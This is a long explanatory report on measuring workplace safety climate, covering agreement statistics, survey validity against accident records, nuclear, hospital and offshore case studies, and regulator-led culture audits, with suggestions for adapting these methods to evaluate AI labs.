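### When individual answers can stand for a group

Safety climate is a shared perception, so a team's average score describes it only if the members roughly agree. If half of a team answers 1 and the other half answers 5, the average is 3, which doesn't reflect anyone's view.

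The most common index of agreement, $r_{wg}$, compares the variance of the actual answers with the variance that random answers would have. O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, explains the formulas. If every one of $A$ answer options is equally likely, the random variance is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{A^2-1}{12}$$

which is 2 on a five-point scale. For one item with an observed variance of $s^2$, agreement is $1 - s^2/\sigma^2$. For a scale of $J$ items with an average variance of $\bar s^2$, it is

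$$r_{wg(j)} = \frac{J\left(1-\bar s^2/\sigma^2\right)}{J\left(1-\bar s^2/\sigma^2\right)+\bar s^2/\sigma^2}$$

Suppose the average item variance is 0.5. Then $\bar s^2/\sigma^2$ is 0.25, and a single item gives an agreement of 0.75. With ten items, the result is

$$\frac{10 \times 0.75}{10 \times 0.75 + 0.25} \approx 0.97$$

The staff agree no more closely than before, but the index is much higher because the scale is longer.

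The within-group agreement index can hide a serious split among staff. If half of a lab's staff answer "disagree" to all ten items and the other half answer "agree", the item variance is about 1, half what random answers would produce, yet the ten-item index is about 0.9. Researchers usually accept anything above 0.70 as sufficient agreement. O'Neill traces that threshold to little more than a phone call. The index also tends to rise as average ratings get closer to the end of the scale, where answers have less room to vary.

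The average deviation is a better check here. It is the average distance between each person's answer and the group mean, and adding more items doesn't inflate it. O'Neill cites a suggested maximum of $A/6$, or 0.83 on a five-point scale. The divided lab has an average deviation of 1, so it would fail.

Disagreement within a workgroup can itself be informative. Hon and Liu describe an Australian study that classified 40 construction and manufacturing workgroups by their level of safety climate and how strongly their members agreed about it. Fourteen groups agreed that safety had high priority, and six agreed that it had low priority. Another six had high averages but mixed opinions, which the study called a "contradictory" climate. The remaining 14 had low averages and little agreement. An evaluator who looked only at averages would confuse the contradictory groups with those that agreed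 safety had high priority.

Agreement within a group also doesn't tell an evaluator whether the scores can distinguish one group from another. Researchers use intraclass correlations for that. Suppose $k$ people answer in each of several groups. Let $MSW$ be the average variance within the groups, and let $MSB$ be $k$ times the variance of the group means. Then

$$ICC(1) = \frac{MSB-MSW}{MSB+(k-1)MSW}$$

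$$ICC(2) = \frac{MSB-MSW}{MSB} = \frac{k \times ICC(1)}{1+(k-1) \times ICC(1)}$$

ICC(1) is roughly the share of the variation in individual answers that comes from differences between groups. ICC(2) is the reliability of a group's average. An ICC(1) of 0.10 means that 90% of the variation is between colleagues in the same group. With 20 respondents per group, the average is still moderately reliable:

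$$\frac{20 \times 0.10}{1 + 19 \times 0.10} \approx 0.69$$

The reliability of a group's average score is 0.36 with five respondents and 0.92 with 100. At an AI lab, an evaluator can therefore learn much more from the average for a large product division than from that for a five-person safety team, even if everyone in both answers honestly.

These values are realistic. On 34 Nordic construction sites with about 16 respondents each, Kines and colleagues found an ICC(1) of 0.08 to 0.19 and an ICC(2) of 0.57 to 0.79. A later analysis of Zohar's factories, cited by the ILO Encyclopaedia, put the reliability of the factory averages at 0.981. With 20 workers per factory, that implies an ICC(1) of about 0.72, which is unusually high. One possible reason is that Zohar's factories used very different technologies, whereas the Nordic sites were all in construction. Larger differences between groups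 raise the ICC, so an evaluator comparing similar labs should expect values closer to the Nordic ones.

Neither index can detect an error that everyone shares. If all employees suspect that their managers will read the answers, they may all exaggerate, and their agreement may even increase.

### The company and the team

Staff can think highly of the company's approach to safety but not of their own team's, or the reverse, because supervisors have discretion in how they apply company procedures. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, therefore measured safety climate at two levels. Organisation-level climate concerns top management and the policies it actually enforces, while group-level climate concerns the practices of the immediate supervisor.

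Zohar and Luria found that organisation-level and group-level climate were broadly aligned, but that groups within one company still differed meaningfully. They also found that organisation-level climate affected workers' safety behaviour only through its effect on group-level climate. Groups differed less where formal procedures left supervisors less discretion. Research at an AI lab is much less routine than factory work, so teams there probably differ more.

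However, the finding about behaviour may not apply to a lab's biggest decisions. A factory worker decides whether to wear a harness while a supervisor watches, but executives decide whether to release a model, so organisation-level climate could affect that decision directly.

Kines and colleagues considered separate questions for each level of management but rejected them because they thought workers might struggle to tell the levels apart, and the questionnaire would have become two or three times as long. The Nordic items therefore refer to managers in general. That is a reasonable compromise on a building site, but at an AI lab it would combine employees' views of a careful research manager with their views of a chief executive who overrules the safety team.

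Even a wide gap between departments may barely move a lab-wide average. Suppose that 360 product staff give their lab an average of 4.2 out of 5 and 40 safety staff give it 2.2. The lab's average is

$$\frac{360 \times 4.2 + 40 \times 2.2}{400} = 4.0$$

If the safety staff had been as satisfied as everyone else, the average would have been 4.2, so their alarm lowers the average by only 0.2 points. The agreement index would not reveal the gap either, because with an item variance of 0.5 inside each department, the ten-item index for the whole lab would be about 0.93. An evaluator has to compare the departments directly to find the gap.

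### A questionnaire for banks

Bank employees resemble AI researchers more than construction workers do, since they work in offices and the harm they can do falls mostly on other people. Sheedy and Griffin (2014), in *Empirical Analysis of Risk Culture in Financial Institutions*, used a scale that borrows its approach from safety-climate research. They call it a risk culture scale because banks use that term, but concede that "climate" might be a better description of what it measures.

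The scale has 22 questions with six answer options, and four factors:

- Valued: the bank genuinely values risk management.
- Proactive: staff identify and address risks early.
- Avoidance: people ignore, downplay or excuse problems and breaches of policy.
- Manager: the immediate manager sets a good example.

High scores are good on every factor except avoidance. Sheedy and Griffin collected 10,730 responses from 113 business units in three large banks. The answers went directly to the university, and the banks received only aggregated results. Response rates were 21%, 40% and 41%.

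The three banks differed significantly, but the largest gap between their average avoidance scores was only 0.30 points, while individual answers had a standard deviation of more than 0.9. Business units differed far more, with the share of favourable scores on avoidance ranging from 28% in the worst unit to 90% in the best, and from 33% to 89% within one bank. Sheedy and Griffin concluded that none of the banks had a uniform culture and that comparing their averages could mislead.

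They also reported that staff within a unit agreed in 95% of cases, using the 0.70 threshold. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the scale has five or six questions per factor. If the researchers used the usual formula for multiple questions, a unit could pass with answers that varied about two-thirds as much as random ones.

As in other industries, senior staff rated the culture more favourably than junior staff. Sheedy and Griffin also write that risk and audit staff tended to think their bank valued risk management less and avoided problems more than other employees thought, but rated their own colleagues and managers more highly. This matches their figures for two of the banks. At the third, risk and audit staff reported slightly more avoidance, but differed from other employees in the opposite direction on the remaining three factors. Safety staff and product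 staff at an AI lab will therefore probably rate its culture differently, but either group could give the more favourable ratings.

### Rewriting the items for AI researchers

The bank scale would need the fewest changes for use in an AI lab, because a researcher can ignore or excuse a problem just as a banker can. Industrial scales would need more. The one that Lyu and colleagues translated, for example, has items about how supervisors treat safety when workers are fixing machines and at the end of a shift. Some older themes still transfer well, including Zohar's questions about promotion and the status of the safety officer.

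| Existing theme | Difficulty at an AI lab | Possible new statement |
|---|---|---|
| Safety while fixing machines | The main danger is not to the person doing the repair | My manager expects full precautions even when we are fixing a failed training run |
| Safety at the end of a shift | Pressure peaks before a launch | My manager insists on complete testing in the last week before a release |
| Breaking safety rules to finish on time | "Safety rules" is too vague | People here skip or shorten required tests to meet a release date |
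| Status of the safety officer | Many people share the role | An objection from the safety team can delay a release |
| Effect of safe conduct on promotion | "Safe conduct" suggests avoiding injury | Delaying a project over a safety concern does not harm a person's career here |
| Level of risk at the workplace | Answers would reflect personal beliefs about AI | None: ask about these beliefs separately |

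Answers on the last theme, perceived risk, would be the hardest to interpret. Kines and colleagues left it out of the Nordic questionnaire because it depends heavily on personality and other individual factors. At an AI lab, people's beliefs about the danger of advanced AI probably influence which team they join. Teams could therefore answer a question about risk very differently for reasons unrelated to how their managers behave. Sheedy and Griffin asked separately about personal risk tolerance and attitudes to risk management, which let them account for individual differences of this kind in their analysis.

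General statements about good intentions would do little to distinguish one workplace from another. When Lyu and colleagues surveyed 1,570 employees of Shanghai Disney Resort, the average score was 4.32 out of 5 for top management and 4.39 for direct supervisors. Such high scores leave little room to distinguish a good department from an excellent one. Statements about specific sacrifices, such as delaying a release, should produce more varied answers.

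Once an evaluator rewrites the items, the Nordic benchmarks no longer apply, and neither does most of the evidence about whether the original scores predict accidents. The new questionnaire needs its own trial, with enough respondents for a factor analysis. Sheedy and Griffin tested their questions about risk-management structures at a medium-sized bank before using them at the three large ones. An evaluator could run a similar trial at a smaller AI company, which would also show whether staff outside the safety team understand the questions as intended.

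## Whether questionnaire scores predict accidents and safe behaviour

Workplaces with better safety-climate scores tend to have fewer accidents. The relationship is modest, and its size depends on who reported the accidents and whether they happened before or after the survey. Cooper and Phillips wrote in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (2004) that researchers had struggled for 25 years to find empirical evidence of a link. The evidence has since improved, mainly because several teams have pooled the results of earlier studies.

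### What the meta-analyses found

Sharon Clarke published one of the first large meta-analyses in 2006. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) drew on 90 studies of what makes workers behave safely or have accidents. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) sorted studies by whether the injuries came before or after the survey. The table also uses figures from *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014), which summarises the first two meta-analyses.

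| Meta-analysis | What it compared | Samples | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke | Climate and earlier accidents | 25 | −0.22 |
| Clarke | Climate and later accidents | 6 | −0.35 |
| Christian and colleagues | A group's shared climate and its accidents or injuries | 6 | −0.39 |
| Beus and colleagues | One person's view of the climate and earlier injuries | 32 (16,011 workers) | −0.16 |
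| Beus and colleagues | A group's shared climate and earlier injuries | 10 (251 groups) | −0.29 |
| Beus and colleagues | A group's shared climate and later injuries | 11 (448 groups) | −0.24 |

The correlations are negative because a better safety climate goes with fewer accidents. "Corrected" means that the researchers increased the size of the correlations to offset the weakening effect of unreliable measurement. An evaluator has to use a real survey, with its flaws, so the uncorrected figure is often more relevant. Beus and colleagues report an uncorrected correlation of −0.22 between safety climate and later injuries.

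Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann (2011) pooled far more data, from 203 samples with 186,440 workers, but asked a broader question about job demands and resources. A supportive environment, which included safety climate, was the resource that most consistently explained safety outcomes. *How is safety climate formed* (2019), a later meta-analysis of what produces a good climate, cites this work and the two meta-analyses before it as showing that climate is a "robust predictor" of safety outcomes. "Robust" here means that the relationship appears consistently, but it may still be weak.

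The correlation also varies a lot between settings. Beus and colleagues estimated the range of true correlations across settings, called a credibility interval, after removing chance differences between samples. For later injuries, it ran from −0.65 to +0.18. Climate may therefore be an excellent guide to injuries in some industries and useless or even slightly misleading in others.

Staff views of management's commitment to safety predicted later injuries more reliably, with a correlation of −0.30 (interval −0.41 to −0.18). Groups that rated safety procedures or safety communication higher had slightly more injuries afterwards, with a correlation of +0.19 in both cases. Those two results came from only 96 groups and may be noise, but an evaluator who can ask only a few questions should ask about management's commitment to safety.

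### Who reports the outcome

Safety climate correlates more strongly with safe behaviour than with accidents. According to Morrow and colleagues, the meta-analyses found correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with workers' own reports of how safely they behave, and −0.22 to −0.39 with accidents and injuries.

Part of this gap is to be expected. Christian and colleagues point out that behaviour is easier to predict than accidents, because accidents are rare and behaviour comes earlier in the causal chain. A worker can ignore the rules for years without getting hurt. But when the same person supplies both the climate rating and the outcome, as in most of the studies of individual workers that Christian and colleagues list, the correlation also reflects that person's mood and answering habits. An employee who likes the company may rate both its managers and their own conduct generously.

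Measuring climate first doesn't solve this problem by itself. Mazzetti, Valente and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*, surveyed 278 construction workers in northern Italy before and after a 16-hour safety course. Workers who had reported a better climate beforehand later reported safer behaviour. But they rated their own behaviour, and did so right after the course, before they had much chance to behave differently on a building site.

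Using a group's average score weakens the bias, because one person's mood then has little effect on the score. Geczik, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *An updated analysis of safety climate and downstream outcomes*, compared departmental averages with firefighters' reports of whether they had been injured in the past year. In the first of two survey waves, which covered 22,719 people in 275 American fire departments, each extra point for management commitment on a 100-point scale went with 2% lower odds of injury. That sounds negligible, but over ten points it compounds to

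$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$$

A ten-point higher score for supervisors' support for safety was associated with about 40% lower odds of injury. But the injuries happened before the survey, and the departments had volunteered to take part.

The best design measures safety climate first and then counts accidents from records that the respondents did not write, but few studies use it. Christian and colleagues classify only ten of their 90 studies as longitudinal, and some of those ten measured something other than climate. A well-designed early study by Zohar (2000) followed work groups in a single manufacturing company for five months and found that climate predicted minor injuries needing medical attention.

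### Accidents also change the answers

Suppose a worker loses a finger in January, the company surveys its staff in June, and colleagues who remember the accident give the company low marks for safety. A researcher who compares the June scores with the past year's injuries will find that low scores go with more injuries, even if the safety climate did not contribute to the accident.

Beus and colleagues argue that studies comparing a safety climate survey with earlier injuries test the effect of injuries on climate. Researchers had usually treated these studies as a slightly inferior way to test whether climate affects injuries. When Beus and colleagues separated them from studies that counted injuries after the survey, the correlation was −0.29 for injuries before the survey and −0.24 for injuries after it. The confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so the data do not show that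 either effect is stronger. However, they show that part of the older evidence that climate predicts injuries reflected respondents' memories of past injuries.

*Examining the effect of safety climate on accident risk through job stress* (Khoshakhlagh, Al Sulaie and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 1,530 male petrochemical workers in Iran, using the Nordic questionnaire. Safety climate had a correlation of −0.52 with accident risk, which the researchers calculated by multiplying the frequency and severity of each man's past accidents. That is more than twice as strong as the correlation with later injuries in Beus's meta-analysis. But nearly everything else in the survey correlated with accident risk about as strongly, including job satisfaction (−0.47) and physical complaints (0.51). Men who had been hurt may simply have viewed the whole job more negatively.

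Even a correlation between scores and later accidents can be misleading, because dangerous workplaces tend to stay dangerous. If a plant has many accidents every year, its staff will notice and give it a low score. Next year's accidents will then appear to confirm the score, but they could have been predicted from the accident log alone.

In *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment*, Bergman, Payne and colleagues (2014) found that a site's past incident rate predicted its future rate much better than its safety climate score did. They matched a 2007 survey of 7,467 employees at 42 sites of a multinational chemical company with more than 14,000 incidents from the two years before and the two years after. The correlation between a site's incident rate in the year before the survey and its rate in the year after was 0.90 for minor incidents and 0.71 for more serious ones. For the climate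 score, the correlation was −0.21 for minor incidents and +0.08 for more serious ones, and the latter is in the wrong direction, since a better climate should go with fewer incidents.

This comparison is a harder test than most studies attempt, but it should be routine. It would be different for an AI lab, because the lab's incident record is short and the lab decides what goes into it. A survey could add more information there than at a chemical plant with good records, but nobody has shown that it does.

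### How long a survey stays informative

Bergman and colleagues wanted to know when a survey goes out of date. They added up the incidents in the first month after the survey, the first two months, and so on up to 24 months. For each period, they calculated how much of the variation in incidents between sites the climate score explained after accounting for the hazards of the site's chemical process, its region and several other differences.

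| Months after the survey | Minor incidents | More serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 10.8% |
| 1–2 | 5.2% | 4.6% |
| 1–3 | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| 1–4 | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| 1–12 | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| 1–24 | 5.4% | 0.9% |

Minor incidents were those that needed first aid or caused less than $10,000 of damage. The more serious category included broken bones and damage of up to $150,000. There were too few fatal or very costly incidents to analyse. The score explained almost none of the variation in near misses over any period.

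The researchers concluded that a survey stops predicting the more serious incidents after three months, and they advised companies to repeat it at least quarterly. Beus and colleagues had also found that climate predicted injuries less well over longer periods. The three-month figure is less trustworthy than the general finding that prediction weakens over time. With 42 sites, a simple correlation must explain about 9% of the variation to be statistically significant, and few of Bergman's figures come close. A single month also contains few serious incidents, so a handful of events could have produced the 10.8% figure.

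A score could lose its predictive value because the safety climate has changed, or because the survey results prompted the company to fix the worst problems. Either could happen quickly at an AI lab.

### American nuclear plants

Nuclear power is the closest analogue to a catastrophic risk from AI, since the accidents that matter most are very rare and would harm people far outside the organisation. An older review from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reported that evidence linking safety culture to safe operation was easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear ones. Morrow and colleagues, two of whom worked for the NRC and one for the nuclear industry's safety institute, later looked for this link in nuclear plants.

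Between June and August 2010, researchers surveyed staff at 63 American nuclear sites, 97% of the total. They invited 6,333 randomly selected people, and 2,876 gave usable answers, an average of 46 per site. The questionnaire measured safety climate, though the researchers called it a safety culture survey. Its final version had 60 items in nine groups, on topics such as management commitment, willingness to raise concerns, decision-making and training.

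They compared each site's average score with 11 performance measures in 2010 and again in 2011. Seven measures came from the regulator and four from the industry institute. An asterisk marks a statistically significant correlation.

| Performance measure | Same year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety allegations made to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
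| Inspection findings that suggested a wider weakness | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Such findings about human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Such findings about identifying and fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Wider weaknesses that the site was not resolving | −0.23 | −0.26* |
| Level of regulatory oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Human error rate | −0.36* | −0.22 |
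| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Worker accident rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Twenty-one of the 22 correlations are negative, and 13 are significant. If the survey had no predictive value and the measures were independent, about one correlation would be significant by chance. The measures overlap, so the 13 significant correlations are weaker evidence than 13 independent results would be, but chance is a poor explanation for them.

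The worker accident rate, which is close to the outcome most other studies use, had no significant relationship with the overall score in either year. Measures of how well people ran the plant were more closely related to the score. This supports the distinction between personal safety and process safety, and suggests that studies of injuries such as cuts and falls may understate what a survey can reveal about the control of a dangerous technology.

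Some of the same-year results could reflect reverse causation, because staff who answered in July already knew about a shutdown in March. The next-year results avoid that problem, but Morrow and colleagues did not test whether the survey predicted 2011 performance better than 2010 performance did. The inspection measures also involve judgement, because inspectors decide whether a finding points to a wider weakness. A plant's reputation might influence both those decisions and the staff's survey answers.

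The estimates are imprecise as well. With 63 sites, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.30 runs from about −0.51 to −0.06. The researchers also entered all nine groups of questions into a single statistical model, which explained 48% of the variation in the next year's allegations. Nine unrelated sets of random numbers would on average explain

$$\frac{9}{63-1} \approx 15\%$$

of the variation, so the result for allegations is strong. The same model explained 15% of the variation in the next year's level of oversight, exactly what random numbers would achieve.

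Some questions were better predictors than others. Sites where staff reported less of a questioning attitude around them had more allegations the next year (a correlation of −0.48). Statements about personal responsibility, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", averaged 6.54 out of 7 and were among the weakest predictors.

This is probably the best single study for an evaluator of AI labs to learn from. But it depended on a regulator that had counted shutdowns, errors and inspection findings in the same way at every site for years, and no regulator has done this for AI labs. None of the 63 sites had a major nuclear accident in the period, so the study could test only whether scores predict smaller signs of trouble.

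### Hospitals that disagree

Hospitals are a useful comparison because there are many of them and their mistakes mostly harm patients, not staff. *Relationship of Safety Climate and Safety Performance in Hospitals* (Singer et al., 2009) studied 91 American hospitals and found that those with a better safety climate had fewer potentially preventable complications, identified from patient records. Frontline staff's views of the climate predicted complications, but senior managers' views did not.

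Rosen and colleagues (2010), in *Hospital Safety Climate and Safety Outcomes*, looked for the same relationship in 30 hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Overall climate was not significantly related to complications, although a few parts of the survey were related to particular ones. Here too, frontline views matched the outcomes more closely than managers' views did.

The studies may not conflict. With only 30 hospitals, Rosen and colleagues could easily have missed a modest relationship. The veterans' hospitals also belong to one system with common policies, so they may differ less from each other. Both teams relied on administrative records, which depend on how thoroughly each hospital codes its complications. Their agreement about managers is more useful to an evaluator, who might learn nothing about a lab's conduct by surveying only its executives.

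Neal and Griffin's 2006 study, which followed 33 groups of hospital staff for five years, also raises a problem of timing. Bergman and colleagues point out that climate in the second year was related to staff accidents in the fifth year, but not in the third or fourth. No obvious theory explains a three-year delay. According to Morrow and colleagues, safe behaviour in the study predicted the following year's accidents but climate did not, perhaps because climate acts only indirectly, by making people more willing to work safely.

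### The injuries that nobody records

All these studies assume that accident records are roughly right. Beus and colleagues cite an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, which suggested that up to two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear punishment or the loss of a bonus. Companies with a poor safety climate may miss a larger share of accidents, because a company where people fear punishment is also likely to have a poor climate. The correlations would hardly change if every company missed the same share.

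Probst and colleagues (2008) measured the effect at 38 contractors on a large American construction site. They compared the injuries in each contractor's official log with medical claims to a shared insurance scheme, which recorded injuries whether or not the contractor had logged them. Contractors with a good safety climate had failed to log 47% of the injuries they should have reported, compared with 81% for contractors with a poor one.

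Apply those shares to two imaginary companies. One has a good climate and 4 injuries per 100 workers, and the other has a poor climate and 10. Their logs would show

$$4 \times 0.53 \approx 2.1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 10 \times 0.19 = 1.9$$

The more dangerous company would appear slightly safer in the logs. A researcher using them would conclude that the survey had failed, although it had correctly identified the more dangerous company. Under-reporting of this kind makes surveys look less predictive than they are, whereas reverse causation and having the same people report both culture and accidents make them look more predictive. No one knows how far these errors cancel out.

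Near misses are even easier to leave out of a log than injuries, so reporting habits may help explain why the climate scores at Bergman's chemical sites did not predict near misses. A site with a good climate may have fewer near misses but report a larger share of them. For the same reason, an evaluator who tested a survey against the incidents AI labs disclose could reject a good survey.

### Snorre A and Deepwater Horizon

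On 28 November 2004, gas escaped from a well beneath Snorre A, the Norwegian platform whose staff had taken a safety culture survey the year before. The gas rose through the seabed under the platform but did not ignite, and nobody died. Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority considered the blowout one of the most serious incidents ever on the country's continental shelf. Its investigators found that people had not followed procedures, had assessed risks poorly and had breached the requirements for well barriers, and that managers had not been involved enough.

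The survey had given a favourable picture of the safety culture. Stian Antonsen compared it with the investigations and found that the two described the culture in dramatically different terms. Staff may have answered honestly and still missed the problem. If everyone on a platform is used to skipping part of a risk assessment, they may still believe that they take risk assessment seriously.

The investigators, however, already knew that the well had failed. Anyone who searches an organisation's records after a disaster will find broken rules, and similar breaches may exist at installations that never have a blowout. Morrow and colleagues list five disasters between 2005 and 2011 for which investigators named safety culture as a contributing cause. These findings may be correct, but they don't show that the culture was unusual without an equally thorough search of organisations that had no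 disaster.

Reviewers surveyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig much closer in time to its disaster, visiting from 12 to 16 March 2010. Transocean, which owned the rig, had commissioned them to review its safety management and culture. On 20 April the well blew out, and the explosion killed 11 people. *Deep Water*, the 2011 report of the US presidential commission on the spill, describes the survey.

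The reviewers considered the rig relatively strong in many of the main aspects of safety management. But 46% of the crew members surveyed felt some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, and 15% felt there were not always enough people to do the work safely. The reviewers also warned that Transocean's front-line crews might believe they knew about all the hazards when they very probably did not.

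The survey did find workers who feared reprisals, but the percentage alone does not show whether that should have alarmed anyone. That depends on how many workers fear reprisals on an ordinary rig. The survey also did not identify the technical problem. On the night of the blowout, the crew misread a pressure test that should have shown them the well was not sealed. No questionnaire could have predicted that particular error, though the warning about overconfident crews came fairly close.

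Both cases became well known because a disaster followed the survey. Nobody writes case studies of platforms that got the same results and then operated uneventfully. The cases show that a disaster can follow a favourable overall assessment, which a weak correlation already implies, but they can't show how often this happens.

### What a typical correlation means for one organisation

Take two workplaces at random and guess that the one with the better climate score will have the better injury record. If scores and records both follow a bell curve, the chance of guessing correctly is

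$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin |r|}{\pi}$$

The correlation of −0.24 that Beus and colleagues found between scores and later injuries gives a 58% chance of being right, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In the nuclear study, the overall score's strongest correlation with a next-year outcome was −0.45, which gives 65%. To be right nine times out of ten, an evaluator would need a correlation of about 0.95, and no survey comes close to that.

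Extreme scores are more informative. With a correlation of −0.24, a workplace in the bottom tenth for climate has about a 19% chance of being in the worst tenth for injuries, compared with about 4% for a workplace in the top tenth. A regulator with hundreds of sites and few inspectors should use that difference to decide which sites to inspect first, although most of the low-scoring sites would not be in the worst tenth for injuries.

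Safety climate predicts injuries at least as well as unguarded physical hazards do, and inspectors rightly take those hazards seriously, so surveys deserve attention too. But survey results are harder to act on, because a low average score does not identify what is wrong, whereas an inspector who finds an unguarded machine can order the company to fix it.

For a frontier AI lab, even the 58% is optimistic. It holds only if the correlation from factories and building sites carries over, which is uncertain because the credibility interval includes zero, and if the evaluator has enough comparable labs to know which scores are high or low. An evaluator could reasonably treat a very poor score as grounds for a closer look, but a good score is weak evidence that the lab is safe. Answers to individual questions may be more useful than the average. If nearly half of a lab's staff said colleagues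 feared reprisals for reporting a dangerous result, the evaluator should find out what happened to the last person who reported one.

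## How third-party culture audits work

In a third-party culture audit, people from outside a company use questionnaires, interviews and company records to judge how it treats safety. A questionnaire alone is not enough to find out, for example, how the company treated the last person who raised a concern. The nuclear industry has the most developed procedure.

### Who starts a nuclear audit

The IAEA assesses a plant's safety culture only when the licence holder asks, so an operator with something to hide can avoid the assessment by not requesting one. According to the IAEA's *ISCA review mission*, at least two experts spend two to three weeks on the assessment, meet senior managers throughout and deliver a detailed report soon afterwards. A follow-up visit usually takes place 18 to 24 months later.

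In the United States, the NRC can start the process itself. It sorts reactors by performance into columns of an "Action Matrix", and a plant in Column 4 has serious or repeated problems. A plant can reach that column gradually or after a single "Red" finding, the most serious grade. The NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 4 (Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone) Inputs* (2022) describes what happens next.

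The plant's owner must first hire assessors from outside the company. The NRC then checks their work and decides how much of it to repeat. If the work was sound, the NRC concentrates on how the owner responded to the problems found. If the assessors missed a department or ran poor focus groups, NRC staff collect that evidence themselves. If the NRC has little confidence in the results, it can do its own complete assessment. When the owner's last assessment is more than twelve months old, the NRC expects a new one.

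This arrangement saves the regulator work, but it lets the company choose and pay the first set of auditors. The NRC's main protection is early involvement. Its staff try to review the method before the assessors use it, and later read the assessors' interview notes. NRC staff generally stay out of the interviews and focus groups because their presence could change what people are willing to say.

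For less serious problems, the NRC asks the plant's owner to commission an independent assessment, then reviews it in less depth. An NRC review team has also recommended letting the agency evaluate safety culture at Column 2 plants, which have milder problems, if circumstances warrant it.

### Collecting the evidence

IAEA teams use documents, questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and observation. The NRC uses all of these except questionnaires, and its April 2025 guidance explains each step in enough detail for another evaluator to copy.

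Assessors ask for a year of minutes from senior management meetings, including those that set budgets, and look for evidence that safety took priority over cost. They also request the documents behind managers' pay and a sample of performance reviews from each department, with names removed. The reviews show whether supervisors followed any instruction to reward caution. Assessors also ask for investigations of past failures, culture assessments from the last five years and records of how the plant fixed reported problems. The agency adds its own file of safety allegations about the site.

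Assessors can count low morale or staff dislike of one manager's style as evidence only if it contributes significantly to a weakness in safety culture. This rule would matter at an AI lab, where employees might be unhappy about pay or a reorganisation for reasons unrelated to safety.

**Questionnaires.** The NRC evaluates the owner's survey instead of running its own. It checks whether the designers tested the questions beforehand, whether managers stayed out of the room while staff answered, and whether staff knew who would see the raw answers. It expects about 80% of people at the site to take part when assessors hand out the survey in person, and 60–70% when they send it by post or online. Neither the 2010 survey of American nuclear sites nor Sheedy and Griffin's survey of banks came close to these rates.

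The agency also disregards comparisons with other sites unless the owner can show that they apply. An owner can't defend a plant's poor result just by pointing out that it beat the industry average.

**Interviews.** Assessors choose interviewees at random from the staff list. They aim to interview about 20% of workers and supervisors in the departments closest to the plant's problems and about 10% elsewhere, plus every department head and all the managers above them. At a plant with 100 people in a troubled maintenance department and 600 in other departments, that means about 80 interviews, plus the managers. The company helps select substitutes for people who are ill or on another shift, but it doesn't choose the original interviewees.

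Interviewers ask for examples. They might ask whether someone has the authority to stop work, whether that person used it in the past year, how their supervisor reacted and whether they would do it again. These questions are much harder to answer with a slogan than "Is safety a priority here?"

Random selection prevents the company from offering only its most loyal staff, but it can miss something that few people know. Suppose that 3 members of a 30-person team saw a colleague punished for raising a concern. If assessors interview six members, the chance that they meet none of the three is

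$$\frac{27 \times 26 \times 25 \times 24 \times 23 \times 22}{30 \times 29 \times 28 \times 27 \times 26 \times 25} \approx 0.50$$

With three interviewees, the figure is 0.72. The NRC therefore has the plant tell all staff how to contact the team privately. But assessors can't use information from a single interviewee unless another source supports it, so a true account from only one witness may never become a finding.

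**Focus groups.** Each discussion lasts 90 to 120 minutes. The discussion leaders check that the people who turn up are the ones they selected, and ask any managers to leave. They promise to keep remarks unattributed "to the extent possible", but warn that colleagues in the group will hear everything and that details of an unusual event could identify the person who described it.

Focus groups cover more people per hour than interviews, and one person's story can remind others of something similar. But a few people can dominate while the rest go along with them. The NRC advises against using focus groups for sensitive subjects or where participants worry about confidentiality, so they are least suitable in workplaces where fear is the main problem.

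**Observation.** Assessors sit in on meetings and watch people work, filling in a checklist of no more than 15 items. They record, for example, whether anyone challenged the leader's assumptions, whether a subordinate raised a concern and whether the superior's response was "open and non-defensive". They aim to watch at least 25 activities in a week if observation is the main evidence on some aspect of the culture, or at least 15 if it supplements other methods. Before they start, they watch several activities together and resolve any differences in how they filled in the checklist.

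For decisions that involve nuclear safety, the checklist has one box for sufficient evidence that proceeding was safe and another for sufficient evidence that it was unsafe. A team that goes ahead because nobody has proved that doing so is dangerous could leave both boxes unticked. This distinction seems useful to anyone watching an AI lab decide whether to release a model.

The NRC acknowledges that people may behave better under observation or save delicate subjects for later. Important decisions are also rare. An assessor can watch 25 shift handovers in a week but may not see a single budget meeting. To make up for this, the team can reconstruct one past event, such as a high-profile disciplinary case, from records and the accounts of those involved. This reveals much more about one decision, but that decision may not be typical and people's memories of it may have changed.

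### Comparing the results

At least two assessors gather evidence separately on each department, and they examine each of the ten traits of a healthy safety culture with at least two methods. The team combines the results only after this work is done. Checking one kind of evidence against others gathered independently is called triangulation. If operators say they can stop work whenever they like, but observers never hear anyone question a plan and the minutes show managers complaining about stoppages, the team has to find out why the evidence conflicts. It can add interviews, request more documents or send more observers.

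IAEA teams first combine their evidence into an "image" of the organisation's culture, then compare it with the agency's list of desirable characteristics. It makes sense to describe the culture before judging it, because assessors who start with the list may notice only what is on it.

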